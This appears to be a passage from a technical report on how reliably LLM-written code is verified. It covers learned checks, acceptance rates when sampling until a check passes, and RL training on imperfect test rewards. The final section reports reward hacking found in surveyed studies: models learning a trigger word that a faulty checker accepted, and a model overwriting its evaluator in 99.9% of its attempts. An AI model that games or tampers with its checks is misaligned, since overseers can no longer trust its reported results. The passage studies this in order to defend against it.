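The first four resemble the sequence of checks in this report. The last doesn't test correctness directly. It presumably works because GPT-4.1 tended to leave such remarks in answers when its reasoning was incomplete. However, it would reject candidate E if E contained the comment `# maybe use a running sum`.

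The search also discarded an early set of checks that looked for nested loops in problems with large inputs. They would have missed D, because they matched only loops over `range(n)` and D loops over `range(len(nums))`. The set also rejected any answer containing the line `for last_diff in dp[j]`, which looks like a fragment of one particular wrong answer.

### Where the learned test results come from

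The checks for parsing and tests only read fields such as `python_ast_parse_ok` and `sample_tests_passed`. A language model fills in these fields after reading the problem and the answer, and leaves a field empty if it cannot determine the value. The rules forbid the checks from executing code, and the paper describes no other step that runs the candidate programs, so the number of tests passed seems to be the model's estimate rather than a result from running the tests.

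Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's software documentation fits this reading, since it describes a separate setting for the model that fills in the fields. The software does let users attach extra data to each answer, which could include real test results. The sandbox mentioned in the documentation is for running the checks.

In simplified form, the test check works like this:

```python
def tests_ok(fields):
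    if fields["can_execute"]:
        for kind in ["tiny_oracle", "sample_tests"]:
            passed = fields[kind + "_passed"]
            total = fields[kind + "_total"]
            if passed is not None and total:
                return passed == total
    return True
```

If there is no test result, the last line returns `True`. The check in effect abstains, and this counts in the program's favour, as abstentions do in the contract checker for teams of agents. This is defensible when the aim is to predict labels from whatever information exists. But a user who sees "tests: passed" cannot tell whether the program passed every test or was never tested.

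Of the five candidates, the checks reject A because its text breaks off after a plus sign, and B because it has the wrong name. C and D pass unless the language model determines from reading them that they would fail a test.

The table gives *F*<sub>1</sub> scores for each language model that ran the search. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also applied the same checks, with no further search, to answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote for the same benchmark.

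| Model that wrote the checks | GPT-4.1's answers: first set → final set | Gemini's answers: first set → final set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47.4 → 79.6 | 43.9 → 78.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 43.7 → 56.8 | 47.7 → 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.6 → 64.0 | 41.2 → 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 37.8 → 49.9 | 41.2 → 58.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 → 37.8 | 41.2 → 41.2 |

These scores appear to be *F*<sub>1</sub> averaged over two classes, correct and wrong answers. GPT-4.1 solved 39.0% of the problems, so on that scale a check that rejects every answer would score about 37.9. Claude Haiku 4.5's checks were therefore no better than rejecting everything. A score of 79.6 means roughly four in five verdicts were right, which is useful for ranking answers but far less accurate than running a decent test suite.

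The method would probably score lower than 79.6 on new problems. The search used the same 182 answers that produced the score, and the score is the best of 27 runs with different values of *α*, *β* and *γ*. The 78.7 on Gemini's answers shows that the checks did not depend on patterns specific to GPT-4.1's answers, but it doesn't show how well they work on other problems. Part of the success may also come from how well GPT-5.4 filled in the fields rather than from the Python functions, which would help explain why weaker models did so much worse with the same method.

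The checks helped somewhat in practice. When GPT-4.1 could run them on a draft before submitting it, its success rate rose from 39.0% to 42.9%, or about seven more problems out of 182.

### Sampling until something passes

A common way to use a combined check is to let the model try again until a program passes. Suppose that each attempt at a task is correct with probability *c*, that every correct program passes, and that a wrong one passes with probability *f*. An attempt then has three possible outcomes. It is correct and passes (*c*), it is wrong and passes ((1 − *c*)*f*), or it fails and the model tries again. Failed attempts leave no trace, so the chance that the accepted program is wrong is

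$$\frac{(1-c)f}{c+(1-c)f}$$

This is the complement of the formula for correctness given a pass, and it does not depend on the number of attempts. With *c* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.05, the chance that a passing program is wrong is 0.045 / 0.145, or 31%, even though the check catches 95% of wrong programs. The next table shows the outcome for different limits on the number of attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Correct program returned | Wrong program returned | Nothing returned |
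|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| 3 | 25.9% | 11.6% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 54.6% | 24.6% | 20.9% |
| 30 | 68.3% | 30.8% | 0.9% |
| No limit | 69.0% | 31.0% | 0% |

More attempts can produce an answer where there was none, but they cannot raise the share of correct programs above 69%. Zhang notes in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) that Stroebl and colleagues concluded in 2024 that no amount of computing removes this ceiling.

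Allowing more attempts per task can increase the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose that a model has a 90% chance of solving half of the tasks on each attempt, can never solve the other half, and *f* is still 0.05. With one attempt per task, about 6% of the accepted programs are wrong. With no limit on attempts, about half are wrong, because the model eventually gets a wrong program accepted on every task it cannot solve. A harness can flag these cases by recording the number of attempts, since a program accepted on the fortieth attempt is much less likely to be correct than one accepted on the first.

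Running a new check on the accepted program helps more than another round of attempts. If the new check also passes only 5% of the wrong programs that reach it, the 31% falls to about 2%. This works only if the new check doesn't miss the same errors as the first, so rerunning the same tests wouldn't help.

### Test verdicts as a training reward

Test results can also train the model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes several attempts at a task and the harness gives each one a reward, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A widely used method called GRPO then compares each reward *r* with the others in its group:

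$$A=\frac{r-\text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose the `max_subarray` sample is the only test, and a group of eight attempts contains two programs like C and six that crash. The mean reward is 0.25, so the programs like C each get *A* = 1.73 and the others get −0.58, and the model learns to write programs like C more often. If the group also contains programs like E, they get the same reward as C, so training does not favor one over the other.

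Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens in the long run if the errors are random. Let *p* be the probability that the model writes a wrong program, and let *J* = *s* − *f*, the share of correct programs that pass minus the share of wrong ones that pass. In their simplified model,

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where *η* sets the speed of learning and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything else on the right is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the direction. If correct programs pass more often than wrong ones, *p* shrinks towards zero and errors only slow the process down. If both pass equally often, the model learns nothing. If wrong programs pass more often, it gets steadily worse. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks showed the same change of direction at *J* = 0.

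Real training stops long before the limit, so the slowdown matters. The two kinds of error may also differ in how harmful they are. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports results from Rad and colleagues in which the final score at *J* = 0.3 was 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 without errors.

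### Random errors

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) added random errors to the test results of 374 MBPP training problems and measured progress on 90 other problems using the true results. Their main experiments used Qwen3 8B, and the score was the average share of tests passed, adjusted for badly formatted answers. Training without the added errors raised the score from 0.487 to about 0.89.

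In the simplest version, the researchers reversed every result in a group with probability *q*. A reversal turns each *A* into −*A*, so on average the model learns from

$$(1-q)A+q(-A)=(1-2q)A$$

With *q* = 0.2, the average signal keeps the right direction and 60% of its strength. Measured scores were within one point of error-free training at error rates up to 20%, about two points lower at 30%, and sharply lower from 40% upwards. The measurements are not precise enough to rule out larger losses. At 20%, for example, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

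The pattern of errors seems to matter as well as their rate. The table compares final scores for Qwen3 8B when each test result had a 10% chance of being flipped.

| What the researchers reversed together | Runs | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no errors) | 4 | 0.884 |
| All results in a group | 6 | 0.883 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 2 | 0.881 |
| All results of one program | 2 | 0.863 |
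| Single results | 2 | 0.852 |

Errors that affect individual programs change the ranking within a group, whereas reversing the whole group either keeps every comparison or flips them all. Two runs per setting are too few to be sure of the size of this difference.

Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model attempted a problem, so a wrong program that was rewarded once would usually fail the next time. They point out that this does not represent a test suite that always misses the same errors. Two further runs came closer to that by having a language model predict the test results instead of running the tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final score was 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the rewards the judge gave kept rising.

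### Errors that repeat

A fixed test suite accepts the same wrong programs every time, so its errors never average out. For example, C always passes if the suite has no all-negative list. Zhang tested how this affects training by training Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B separately with two rewards, one from MBPP's original tests (about three per task) and one from the extra tests in MBPP+ (about 105 per task). Everything else was the same, including the 250 training tasks and the 400 training steps. Zhang ran each version five times and scored the results on 292 other tasks with the extra tests.

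Training on the weak tests inflated the reward but barely changed the model's ability:

| Measure | Difference between the two versions |
|---|---|
| Reward during training | 8.37 points higher with the weak tests |
| Success on other tasks | 0.20 points lower with the weak tests |

The 90% interval for the second difference runs from 0.42 points in favour of the weak tests to 0.74 points against them. Before the experiment, Zhang set 1.5 points as the largest loss that would count as harmless.

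Zhang classified all 2,821 apparent false accepts, which are rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed 47.6% as wrong. The interval is wide (36% to 61%) because many of the programs came from the same tasks. Many of the others had run into faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or resource limits. The confirmed share was 68.8% under the audit's first set of rules and fell as Zhang found more such cases.

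The weak tests kept rewarding wrong programs during training. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false accept, so only programs that the extra tests rejected received a positive signal. Yet the share of rewards going to false accepts did not grow during training, and samples from the untrained model already contained the same typical wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that training with the weak tests failed to correct the model's existing mistakes rather than teaching it new ones.

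That also makes the damage predictable. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the 77 tasks with at least one such program, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training were false accepts, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. A team could use such a sample before training to decide which tasks need better tests.

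The small difference in ability is limited evidence that the weak tests did little harm. Training improved success on the other MBPP tasks by less than three points with either reward, so there was little improvement for weak tests to reduce. Similar experiments with two other models showed the same pattern of rewards, and doubling the number of steps did not increase false accepts. However, all three models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. On the held-out tasks with weak original tests, the model trained on original tests did 1.6 points worse. Zhang examined this only after seeing the data, and most of the difference came from five tasks.

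### Errors that the model can learn to cause

C's mistake earns a reward on `max_subarray` and perhaps a few similar tasks. Other false accepts work on any task, and the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey suggest these are far more dangerous. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic problems, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The model learned to use the word, and its true success rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When the trick worked only half the time, the model did not adopt it.

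A generated program can bypass the checks more directly if it can access the files used to evaluate it. In another study in the survey, a small model could overwrite its evaluator. By the end of training, it did so in 99.9% of its attempts, and 1.2% of its programs were correct. A harness can prevent this by keeping its tests and verdict out of the program's reach. During training, that protection has to withstand a very large number of attempts, and any attempt that gets through can earn a reward.
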